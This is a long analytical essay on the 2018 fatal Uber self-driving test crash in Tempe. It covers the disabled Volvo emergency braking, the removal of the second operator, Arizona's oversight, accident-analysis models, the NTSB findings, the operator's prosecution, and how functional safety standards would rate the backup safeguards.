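Uber ATG switched off City Safety even though the ADS could not do the same work. The ADS braked less hard than City Safety and would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. These limits would have mattered less with City Safety on, because Volvo designed it to slow a car even when a collision is unavoidable.

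The arrangement also removed protection when the operator was more likely to need it. Volvo's warning and automatic braking were available while she drove by hand, but engaging the ADS turned both off just when her attention became more likely to lapse. The NTSB notes that federal standards required neither function, so the SUV still met every federal standard it had met when it left Volvo's factory.

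### Who would have noticed

A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors usually looked at the video only after someone had reported possible misconduct. The person most likely to report it was a colleague in the next seat, and the operator had none from 25 October 2017. Removing the second operator therefore probably weakened the video checks too, though this is an inference. The NTSB says that the second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties, and that poor oversight made the loss of that person worse, but it does not say that reports of misconduct declined. Its count of 18 phone violations covers April 2017 to February 2018 as a whole, so it cannot show whether violations rose after the change.

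The car lost other observers at about the same time, when Uber ATG ended its free public rides and stopped carrying passengers in November 2017. In the same month, according to the email that Business Insider obtained, its engineers suppressed the car's emergency manoeuvres. Within about two months, the company had taken the second observer out of the car and given the remaining one more to do in an emergency. It had no dedicated safety manager to consider the two changes together.

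### The state and the person in the seat

Arizona's governor set the state's testing rules by executive order. His August 2015 order required only that someone, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, direct its movement if necessary. He issued another on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required developers of cars with nobody inside to state in writing, among other things, that the car could reach a safe condition by itself if its driving system failed. Developers who kept a person in the car had only to obey existing federal and state law. In effect, the state accepted a person in the car as a substitute for the car's ability to reach a safe condition by itself.

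Arizona's order referred developers to federal rules that did not exist, because NHTSA had set no standards for automated driving. NHTSA's guidance, in turn, left the supervision of testing largely to the states. The agency traditionally regulates vehicles while the states regulate drivers, but the NTSB points out that this division may not suit a test car, in which it can be unclear whether the computer or the person is in control.

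Uber had already relied on its drivers in California, where it claimed to need no state permit because a driver was present, according to *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019). California's regulators disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations, and Arizona's governor then encouraged Uber to test in his state.

Applying Arizona's rules for driverless cars to occupied ones might not have changed much, because the state had no process for checking the statements those rules required.

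### Why the failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Engineers use several safeguards against a hazard because the chance that all of them fail together can be far smaller than the chance that any one fails. Multiplying the individual failure probabilities gives the combined chance only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that one's failure does not change the chance that another fails. The figures below are illustrative and do not measure Uber's system.

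Suppose that the software misses 1 encounter with a pedestrian in 1,000, and that the operator misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 encounter in 100,000.

Now suppose that the operator looks away a third of the time and sees nothing while she does. She misses a third of all encounters and 1 in 100 of the rest, or about 34 per cent. Both then miss

1/1,000 × 0.34 ≈ 1 encounter in 3,000.

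The risk is 34 times higher, although the software is as good as before. The share of time spent looking down matches the 34 per cent that the NTSB measured on the crash trip. The example somewhat exaggerates the danger, because a person who looks down for one second can often look up in time.

A difference of that size matters for a fleet. If a pedestrian had crossed in front of the car on one in ten of the fleet's 50,000 laps (again a made-up share), there would have been 5,000 encounters. At a rate of one double miss per 100,000 encounters, the chance of at least one would have been about 5 per cent. At one per 3,000, the company should have expected one or two.

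In that example the operator's lapses have nothing to do with the software's. In practice, the same conditions can defeat both. Suppose that nine in ten of the software's misses happen in difficult scenes, such as a person crossing between junctions at night, and that even an attentive operator misses 1 in 20 people in such scenes. When the software has missed someone, the chance that she misses them too is

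0.9 × 1/20 + 0.1 × 1/100 = 4.6 per cent,

and both miss about 1 encounter in 22,000, although nobody is distracted. So a developer needs to know how often operators miss the particular people that the software misses. Figures from ordinary driving do not supply that. On Mill Avenue, Uber's engineers had given the software no goal for someone crossing where Herzberg did, and a driver would not have expected anyone there either.

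Automation complacency can make one safeguard fail more often as the other improves. If the software misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and an operator who has learned to distrust it also misses 1 in 100, both miss 1 in 10,000. If engineers then make the software ten times better, it misses only 1 in 1,000. But if the operator relaxes and looks away a third of the time, both now miss 1 in 3,000, which makes the test more than three times as dangerous as before the improvement.

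A tenfold improvement in the software reduces the risk only if the operator's miss rate rises less than tenfold. In a simulator experiment by Fu and colleagues, most participants hit the one pedestrian that a previously faultless car failed to detect, which suggests that the rise can be steep. A short simulator session cannot show what happens over months of shifts, but the result is a good reason for developers to measure operators' attention again after each software improvement.

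In the example, a second operator would probably help more by stopping the first from looking away than by acting as an independent check. That would bring the risk back from 1 in 3,000 towards 1 in 100,000. It would not cut the risk by a further factor of a hundred, because both people watch the same car, which usually drives well, and grow used to it together.

### Barriers with holes

Safety researchers have competing accounts of how accidents like this happen, the best known of which comes from the British psychologist James Reason. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through. Some holes are errors by the people closest to the event, while others are latent holes that designers or managers created long before.

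Tempe fits this account because almost any working safeguard might have prevented the death. Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed only another 2.1 feet to get clear of the SUV. At her pace of about 5.8 feet per second, that would have taken less than 0.4 seconds, so a safeguard that delayed the car by that long could have saved her.

Fault tree analysis, an older engineering method, leads to a similar result. An analyst works back from an event to its causes, joining them with "and" where all were necessary and with "or" where any one would have been enough. Stanton and colleagues used only "and" in their fault tree for this crash. This supports the result less than it seems to, because they were describing an event that had already happened and so left out alternative causes.

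However, the Swiss cheese model overstates the role of chance in the Mill Avenue crash, because few holes had to align. On every lap that this operator supervised alone, Volvo's automatic braking was off and the second seat was empty, and Arizona had reviewed nothing. Only the software's reading of pedestrians and the operator's attention varied from moment to moment. On that trip she was looking down a third of the time.

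Reason's idea of latent conditions can accommodate this, because one decision by managers can open holes in several barriers. But the connections are easily lost when investigators apply the model. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a method built on it, sorts causes into categories at four levels, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences. Stanton and colleagues filed the disabled Volvo brake under the technological environment and the operator's alleged viewing under routine violations, and their table does not connect the two. Arizona does not appear in the table because the standard scheme stops at the company. Fixed categories do let investigators compare many crashes, which helps show whether a cause recurs.

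### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that "safety is a system property, not a component property", as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), a blog post on her work. She also distinguishes safety from reliability, and returns to that distinction in *Safety III* (2020). A system can be unsafe even when every part does what its designers specified.

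Nancy Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a public agency, has to keep a process within safe limits. To do that, it needs a way to act on the process, an accurate idea of the process's state, and feedback.

The model fits the Tempe crash because hardly anything had broken. The final report mostly shows missing feedback. The operator got no signal when the ADS suppressed braking, supervisors rarely watched the video of her, and Arizona received no testing plan to question. Operators kept encountering jaywalkers, but the software still didn't assign them a goal when predicting their paths.

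When Stanton and colleagues applied STAMP to the crash, they also found failures at every level, but concluded that these were mainly failures of control rather than feedback. They worked from press coverage and the NTSB's preliminary report, before the agency had disclosed the one-second wait or how rare the video checks were. Based on the final report, feedback failures look like the larger part of the problem.

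STAMP does not rank causes. It counts both a missing federal rule and a driver who is not watching the road as inadequate control, and does not help a regulator decide which to deal with first. It is also slow to apply, and Stanton and colleagues note that complicated human and organisational factors are harder to place in it.

### Maps of decisions

AcciMap, a method devised by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, maps the decisions and events behind an accident on levels from equipment up to government and links them with arrows. Stanton and colleagues compared eight methods on the Tempe crash and judged AcciMap the most suitable for road accidents. Their map has 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon write that the method helps by shifting attention from the driver and the pedestrian to the wider influences on them. Of the methods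 compared, it covers most fully the competition between companies to field the first driverless car and the dispute that moved Uber's testing to Arizona.

The map repeats the early confusion between Uber's own restrained braking and Volvo's disabled system. Because it treats the two as one item, it doesn't show how they depended on each other. The study also describes the road as unlit, which the NTSB's final report contradicts.

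The other weakness is in the AcciMap method, which by Stanton and colleagues' own scoring covers six of Rasmussen's seven principles of how accidents arise. It leaves out how systems drift from safe to unsafe over time under pressures such as cost. That drift best describes Uber ATG's autumn of 2017, when a series of changes within a few weeks left one person responsible for more and more.

Macrae comes closest to describing these loops. The study draws on 48 documents, including the NTSB's reports, Uber's safety reviews and press investigations, and identifies five kinds of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with what people know) and cultural. Macrae argues that people at the company believed human vigilance was dependable and built a testing programme that relied on it. In this account, the belief and the programme reinforced each other, and a shortage of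 safety expertise let both persist. The study also links the safeguards to commercial aims, connecting the move to one operator with the pursuit of more test miles, and action suppression with passenger comfort.

Those commercial links are the least certain part, since they rest largely on press accounts, and the engineers gave safety as the reason for restraining the car in their email. The crash is also limited as evidence for the framework, because Macrae derived the five categories from it. Macrae calls them provisional. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, applies them to artificial intelligence in healthcare, which is a better test of whether they hold elsewhere.

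Macrae also uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. The interference between Uber's radars and Volvo's is an interaction of this kind, because adding one safety-related sensor disturbed another. But the companies fixed it by changing a frequency, which counts against inevitability in this case.

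### Was the pattern visible beforehand?

In hindsight, it is easy to connect decisions that nobody connected at the time. Some of the danger was hard to see, such as how changing an object's label affected the software's forecasts.

Uber ATG knew that an operator's attention could fail. By February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Its training for encounters with jaywalkers shows that it expected operators to deal with this hazard.

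There had also been warnings, both outside and inside Uber. In 2017 the NTSB found that the causes of a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, included a driver's inattention and overreliance on automation. It asked six carmakers to develop better ways to detect and alert disengaged drivers. Uber was not one of the six and was testing a different kind of system, but its operators also had to watch a car that drove itself. According to press reports that Macrae cites, an experienced manager at Uber had raised concerns that the fleet had outgrown the staff available to review its near misses.

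The repairs after the crash show that the changes were possible, but not that they would have looked urgent to a team whose vehicles had not yet hit anyone.

### Was each decision sensible by itself?

Most of the decisions had reasonable justifications. Needless hard braking is dangerous, the radars did interfere with each other, and the tablet did make logging easier. Supervisors cannot watch every hour of video, and having a person in the car does add a layer of protection.

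Each of these changes is defensible only under a certain condition. Holding back the brakes is reasonable if the operator is alert, using one operator is reasonable if someone checks on her, and checking rarely is reasonable if colleagues report what they see. The NTSB says that the effect of removing one layer depends on what the remaining layers can do. A manager could approve every change in good faith and still leave the last condition unmet, because a lone operator has no colleague in the car to report what she does.

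The operator broke a clear rule, and the failures of the other safeguards would not have mattered if she had watched the road. But Uber ATG had already caught other operators doing something similar, so its plan had to work even when an operator broke that rule.

Breaking the loop need not have taken much of the supervisors' time. If they had watched five minutes of video from each of the 254 Tempe operators every week, the work would have taken about 21 hours, or 80 minutes for each of the 16 supervisors. These checks would probably have exposed this operator if she behaved on earlier shifts as she did on the night of the crash.

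## Company safety management and the question of responsibility

Regular checks of the cabin video would have taken supervisors little time, but someone at Uber ATG had to see the need for them. Uber ATG had no safety manager, whose job in companies that run dangerous operations is usually to look for hazards, judge how serious they are and make sure that staff follow the rules.

### Who was in charge of safety

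Uber ATG had a technical team for system safety, and Uber had a safety team for its ride-hailing business, according to the NTSB's operations report. Nobody was responsible for safety in the daily running of the test fleet. The division had no formal safety plan, which normally sets out who must assess which risks. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager. One person therefore had to keep the cars testing and also judge when testing had become too dangerous.

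Instead of a safety plan, the division had Uber's eight company-wide "norms". None mentions safety. The closest is "We do the right thing. Period." Another encourages bold bets and includes the line "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter". That is reasonable advice for a software company, but less so for one testing cars among pedestrians.

Uber ATG had specific safety rules but applied some of them unevenly. Its policy required drug tests before hiring, at random and after a crash. The only employees tested before hiring had started by May 2017, and the operator joined that June. She never took a drug test, even after the crash, although her supervisor came to the scene and could have asked her to.

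The NTSB treated the missing tests as evidence of a poor safety culture, its term for the shared values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation manages safety. Investigators can easily reason in a circle about safety culture, inferring a bad one from the failures that led to a crash and then using it to explain the same failures. The missing drug tests avoid this problem because they played no part in the crash. They are separate evidence that managers did not enforce their own rules. A police drug-recognition expert examined the operator that night and found no grounds for testing her, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor.

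### Pressure to show progress

After becoming Uber's chief executive in August 2017, Dara Khosrowshahi considered closing the money-losing self-driving division, according to New York Times reporting relayed by ABC15, a Phoenix television station. A briefing in Pittsburgh the following spring changed his mind. He was due to visit Arizona in April 2018, and Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* describes staff as anxious about giving him a test ride without mistakes. Uber had planned to launch a self-driving car service in Arizona by December 2018, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

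The cars were far from ready for that. Internal documents obtained by the Times showed them struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, according to 12 News. They had trouble in construction zones and next to taller vehicles. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported about 5,600 miles between interventions on California roads. Companies count interventions differently and drive on different roads, but those differences probably don't explain a gap of more than 400 times.

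The removal of the second operator is the clearest link between this pressure and a weakened safeguard. It let Uber ATG run more test vehicles and doubled the miles two drivers could log, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. Some employees objected on safety grounds, and one safety driver emailed concerns to Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber ATG. A software engineer compared the merged job to "watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time". The commercial motive for this change is better documented than any commercial motive for the limits on emergency braking.

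### The warning five days earlier

Meyhofer received a broader warning on 13 March 2018, when Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran the tests, sent an 890-word email to him, vice president of software Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the email that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018).

Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes more of the email, in which Miller said that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February". He added that operators were rarely fired for repeated infractions and that several seemed not to have been "properly vetted or trained". He urged the division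 to build a culture rooted in safety.

Miller's figure of one damaged car every other day means about 14 in February alone, which is hard to reconcile with Uber ATG's records of 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months, or about two a month. But the 37 include only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller may also have counted damage that happened under manual control or was too minor to be recorded. His complaint about discipline better matches the NTSB's evidence that half of the operators the company caught using phones at the wheel kept their jobs.

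Miller's email is strong evidence because he wrote it five days before the crash, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. Uber did not dispute its contents in its reply to Fortune, and said that its internal safety review had covered the information. It is less certain that the warning could have prevented the death. Executives had little time to investigate, and only an immediate halt to testing, or a second person in every car, would have made much difference by 18 March. However, most of what Miller described had been going on for longer, and a safety manager would have had months to notice it.

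### The reviews

Uber ATG stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and later held two reviews. Its own staff carried out the first, in separate groups for operations, technology and organisation. They recommended that test cars have an independent system that could brake automatically when a collision was imminent, similar to the Volvo function the company had turned off. They also recommended that software pass its offline and test-track checks "consistently" before it went onto public roads, which suggests that it had not always done so.

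An outside consultancy then reviewed the division's safety culture. It mainly advised the division to build a safety management system, a formal way of controlling risk that is common in aviation. Such a system has four parts: policies that say who is responsible for what, a process for finding and reducing risks, continual checks that the precautions work, and training and communication that reach all staff. Uber ATG had been weak in every part, but its weak checks bear most directly on the crash. The company had a rule against phones and a camera filming the operator, but hardly anyone used the footage to check whether the rule was being followed.

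Uber ATG set up a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in safety. It moved the operational safety and training teams there from the operations department, so that the people judging the risks no longer worked for those running the tests. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

When investigators visited in May 2019, the safety management system was still at an early stage, and Uber expected to need four or five years to complete it. The NTSB thought the organisational changes could be the most valuable in the long term, but said only that the planned system and the closer oversight of operators began to address the deficiencies. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

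Some employees doubted that the changes went deep enough. Ten current and former staff described to Business Insider a paranoid culture in which people thought promotions were political. The publication also saw survey results in which staff said they felt good about the safety of the cars but were stressed.

At a company meeting in November 2018, Khosrowshahi told employees that "we did screw up", according to Business Insider's *We have screwed up*. Meyhofer defended the division at the same meeting by citing an 83 per cent trust score from a survey. A source told Business Insider that the score measured how employees felt about the company's commitment to safety. Even so, the score would be weak evidence of safety, since complacent staff also feel confident.

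### The probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell ...". It said that Uber ATG contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The board also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

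In American criminal law, "probable cause" means reasonable grounds for an arrest or a charge. The NTSB uses the phrase for the most likely explanation of an accident, and it investigates to prevent another one. Its regulations describe an investigation as a fact-finding proceeding with "no formal issues and no adverse parties", and nobody cross-examines witnesses or argues for an accused person. The order in which the NTSB listed the causes is therefore not a ranking of guilt, although press reports often treated it as one.

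Arizona law required Herzberg to use a crosswalk, because the intersections on either side had traffic signals, and to give way to vehicles. It also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians, wherever they are. The NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the SUV, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would slow down. Her crossing helps explain the collision, but the board also held that Uber ATG should have expected people to cross between intersections, so her breach of the rules does not excuse the failures of the software or the operator.

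Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, added a concurring statement six days after the board adopted the report. He objected to calling the crash an accident, since accidents are unforeseeable and this crash was "predictable and avoidable", with only its time and place impossible to know beforehand.

Landsberg found automation complacency in the company as well as in the operator. In his account, Uber ATG dropped the second person partly because everything was going so well, the same reasoning that leads an operator to stop watching. He also blamed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while accepting that some would call this blaming the victim, and he criticised NHTSA for offering only voluntary guidance. He went beyond the evidence when he wrote that the operator spent 34 per cent of the trip looking at her phone. The video shows only that she was looking down towards where she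 had put a phone.

### The courts

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within eleven days of the crash, so no civil court examined the company's conduct towards her. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement spared Uber a trial that might have set a precedent on who is liable when an autonomous vehicle kills someone.

The Maricopa County Attorney's office, which normally handles criminal cases in Tempe, had a potential conflict of interest and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, decided not to prosecute Uber (Fortune, 2019). Her office wrote in a letter that it had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to KQED.

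Prosecutors made their decision eight months before the NTSB published its evidence on Uber ATG's safety management and the one-second delay in braking. They might have reached the same decision with that evidence. Poor safety management is not a crime in itself, and Uber had no testing rules to break because Arizona had set none for cars with a person inside. Ordinary criminal law still applied to the person in the driver's seat.

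Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, two and a half years after the crash. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, on 28 July 2023, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

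Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide but pleaded guilty to endangerment. In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death through criminal negligence. Endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not harm follows. Her plea meant accepting that she had created such a risk, but the court did not have to decide whether her inattention caused Herzberg's death, and no jury weighed her responsibility against Uber's.

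The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court can later reduce to a misdemeanour if the defendant completes probation. Her three-year probation was due to end in July 2026.

### The case against the operator

Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only," which was to keep her eyes on the road. Uber ATG had designed the test expecting the software to make mistakes, and it paid Vasquez to catch them. Her three weeks of training covered jaywalkers and the limits of the automated driving system. She signed a statement that she had read the driver policies and would follow them, and posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe carried a reminder that phones were not allowed in the driver's seat.

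Herzberg would very probably have survived if Vasquez had looked up a few seconds sooner and braked, so the job did not demand exceptional reflexes.

Research on failing attention does not excuse everything either, because Vasquez's account began streaming the show before the drive could have bored her. If boredom excused that, a company could never hold any monitor responsible for doing the job, and test cars with a person on board would be no safer than cars without one. Uber ATG had also fired operators for using their phones, so it did enforce its rule against phone use, though unevenly.

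Arizona law forbids viewing a television image or other visual display while driving, with some exceptions. Whether supervising a self-driving car counts as driving is legally debatable, but Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road either way.

### The case against the design

Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, told the court that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen." His argument is that, even if she looked away, Uber ATG had given her a task that people are known to do badly and then removed most of the safeguards that might have caught her failure.

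The NTSB treated Vasquez's distraction as typical of automation complacency, which supports much of this. Marc Green concludes on his website Visual Expert that the board contradicted itself. He praises its analysis as largely competent because it considered how badly people supervise automated cars, but he does not understand how the board could then agree with the Tempe police that Vasquez caused the crash.

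The contradiction depends partly on what "cause" means. The board can name the operator's lapse as the cause, since that was the last point at which the death could have been prevented, and also hold that other people made the lapse likely. But Green has a point about emphasis. If the lapse was typical, replacing Vasquez with another operator would not have removed the danger, and a reader who stops at the first line of the finding will miss that. The board's six recommendations support his view, since all of them went to agencies, the state and the company.

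*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone, to respond instantly when an automated car fails. On Mill Avenue, however, the car had been approaching a visible pedestrian for several seconds, so an instant response was not necessary. The article also classes the car as Level 3 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which means the driver may stop watching until the car asks for help. Uber's rules required Vasquez to keep watching. Her position was still awkward, because she had to supervise constantly a car that seemed able to drive itself for long stretches.

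The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations where the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which that person had only limited control. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish developed the idea from earlier cases, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

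Several facts about Tempe fit her description. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. "People were blaming everything on her," one Uber employee told Business Insider. According to Morris, Uber had earlier blamed a safety driver when its cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, but it emerged two months later that the self-driving system was at fault.

Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone fits less well in two respects. Vasquez had more control than the phrase implies, because the brake pedal and steering wheel worked and would have overridden the ADS at once. The NTSB also did not shield the company, since it traced the lapses in oversight to Uber ATG's culture in the same paragraph that named the operator. The concept therefore describes the criminal proceedings better than the NTSB's investigation.

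In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Brad Templeton thinks the insiders who blamed the safety driver were partly right, because every prototype makes dangerous mistakes and the safety of a test depends on the person watching it. But Uber's protocols and managers put that person in the seat alone, so on this view her fault is also evidence against the company. That seems the most defensible reading of the record. Vasquez could have prevented the death that night by doing her job, and Uber ATG could have prevented it in several ways months earlier, when no lapse of attention was involved.

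### Where was she looking?

Vasquez's account of her attention has changed. She told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". She told NTSB investigators that she had been using the dashboard tablet and that her company phone was on the passenger seat. By 2023 her lawyers were saying that she had been reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

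Data from the tablet rule it out as the distraction. The operator's lawyers say neither phone was at the bottom of the centre console, but the cabin video shows her putting one there before the drive.

But the video cannot show whether she was watching the show or mostly listening to it. The lawyers' version could be true, because a phone on her right knee and one at the bottom of the console would both draw her eyes down and to the right. According to the NTSB's operations report, the second operator's duties had included communicating with the operations base, and after October 2017 there was no second operator. Comparing the work phone's message logs with the timing of her glances would test the lawyers' version.

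What was on the operator's phone matters more for how harshly to judge her than for whether she broke the rules. Uber ATG allowed drivers to use a hands-free device for official purposes only if it was mounted in the vehicle, and it banned texting even at a red light. A phone on the knee broke that policy whatever was on the screen. But if she was reading messages from colleagues, her work was distracting her, and Uber had a more direct part in the distraction.

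## What safety standards require of backup safeguards

The courts judged one safeguard after it had failed, but engineers who design backups for chemical plants, railways and cars must decide in advance how much to rely on each one, and they quantify that reliance where they can. Their field, functional safety, is based on IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electrical and electronic systems, including their software, that keep a machine in a safe state or bring it to one.

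### How a safeguard earns credit

An engineer first estimates how often a hazard would injure someone without safeguards, and then what rate of injury would be tolerable. If an unguarded machine would injure someone once a year and the tolerable rate is once in 1,000 years, the safeguards together must cut the risk by a factor of 1,000. Each safeguard counts for part of that reduction, and one that fails at most one time in ten counts for a factor of ten.

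IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, for functions in frequent use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 per million to 1 per 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 10 million to 1 per million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 per 10 million hours |
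| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per billion to 1 per 100 million hours |

The middle column applies to functions that a machine needs no more than about once a year. Higher levels require not only a lower failure rate but also stricter methods of specifying, reviewing and testing, because design mistakes in software have no steady, measurable rate.

The car industry has its own version, ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how bad the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm. The last factor, called controllability, accounts for a human's ability to step in. If a failure could kill someone in an everyday situation, the requirement gets grade D when fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm,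 C when at least 90 per cent could, and B when at least 99 per cent could. The controllability estimate assumes a trained driver who is fit to drive and obeys the law, although the developer is also supposed to consider foreseeable misuse.

ISO 26262 also lets a developer split one strict requirement between two channels. Two grade B channels can together meet a grade D requirement, but only if they are sufficiently independent. The developer must show that no single cause can disable both and that a failure in one cannot spread to the other. Without that evidence, each channel must meet grade D by itself.

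### Four tests for a protection layer

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, use a stricter checklist before they count a safeguard as an independent protection layer. The layer must be specific, meaning that it is meant to prevent or limit one particular hazardous event. It must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem. It must be dependable, which usually means failing no more than one time in ten, and it must be auditable, so that people can regularly check that it still works. No one was required to apply this checklist to test cars, but it suits them well.

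Uber ATG's emergency response failed most of these requirements. It was not specific, because it had to avoid needless braking as well as collisions, and it was not dependable, because it almost never braked hard for a real hazard that persisted through the one-second wait. Nor was it independent, because it relied on the same detections, labels and forecasts as the software that planned ordinary driving, so an emergency began only when those forecasts included a collision. It did meet the audit requirement, because Uber ATG recorded the data and could replay them through any version of its software.

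Volvo's City Safety was a better candidate. It was designed to prevent or soften collisions, and it had its own camera, radar and software. It was not fully independent, because it shared the brakes with the ADS and the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Outsiders could test it on a track, and the NTSB notes that a Volvo control module recorded each activation.

Whether Volvo's automatic braking was dependable depends on what counts as a failure. In Volvo's simulation of 20 variations on the crash, the car hit Herzberg in three, or 15 per cent. That is above the 10 per cent limit for SIL 1 if the braking's job is to avoid the pedestrian. If its job is to keep the impact below 10 mph, it succeeded every time. But even 20 successes out of 20 would be weak evidence, because a brake that fails one time in ten would pass 20 random trials about 12 per cent of the time. It takes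 29 passes in a row to push that chance below 5 per cent. Volvo's variations were also not random trials. On the test car, the braking earned no credit as a safeguard because it was switched off.

The operator fails the test of specificity because she also had to log events on the tablet. Her eyesight was independent of the car's sensors, but her attention probably depended on how well the ADS drove. She also does poorly on the audit test. A camera filmed her on every shift, and Uber ATG had caught 18 operators using phones, but it kept no record of the checks that found nothing, so nobody could calculate how often operators failed.

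Process plants count human operators as a safeguard, typically one that reduces risk by a factor of ten, but usually only where a clear alarm indicates what to do and the operators have at least ten minutes to do it. The operator in Tempe got an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact.

### One third against one in ten

On the crash trip, the operator was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the SUV was moving. A safeguard that is unavailable a third of the time exceeds SIL 1's one-in-ten failure limit by a factor of more than three. The operator would also fall into ISO 26262's lowest class of controllability, which earns no credit.

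But the share of time she spent looking down overstates the failure rate, because she could have looked up in time from many of those glances. The glances in her last three minutes allow a rough correction. An operator who looked at the road as the SUV reached the straight had about 2.7 seconds to begin full braking. If she took 0.9 seconds to respond, like the drivers in Merat and Jamson's simulator, she could have kept looking down for another 1.8 seconds and still stopped. So a glance was dangerous only while more than 1.8 seconds of it remained.

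The NTSB published how many times the operator looked away from the road, how many of those looks lasted at least three seconds, and the length of the longest, but not the length of each. From these figures, the share of dangerous moments can be estimated at between about 8 and 30 per cent. If she took 2.4 seconds to respond, as people supervising an automated car did, the margin shrinks to 0.3 seconds and the share is at least 14 per cent. She probably did not meet the SIL 1 limit, but it is uncertain by how much she missed it.

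Other differences are harder to correct for. A driver can look at the road without noticing someone on it, so the true failure rate could be higher. The figures also come from a single trip, which investigators examined because it ended in a death, and the operator's other shifts may have been better. IEC 61508 assigns its levels to technical systems, not to people. A car in city traffic needs its backup far more than once a year, so a strict reading of the standard would use failures per hour, a measure that can't sensibly be applied to someone who glances down several times a minute.

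### When nothing breaks

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 distinguish random failures, such as a component wearing out, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause and recur until somebody changes the design or the way people make or use the product. By that definition, Uber ATG's rule of discarding an object's history could count as a systematic failure, because only a change to the software could fix it.

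Such a failure is hard to find beforehand. Engineers usually look for one by checking a system against its specification, but on Mill Avenue the software mostly did what its specification called for. Software that learns from data may not have a complete specification to check against, since nobody can write down every way a person with a bicycle might appear in lidar data at night.

ISO 26262 covers faults, while ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", adds the functional insufficiencies of systems that depend on complex sensors, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). A functional insufficiency is a limit in what a system can do even when every part works. ISO published a preliminary version of ISO 21448 in January 2019, ten months after the crash, and the full standard in 2022.

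Under this method, developers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. They sort driving scenarios by whether each is hazardous and whether it is already known. They reduce the known hazardous ones by improving the function, restricting where it operates or changing what the driver has to do. They look for the unknown ones through testing and analysis, then must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

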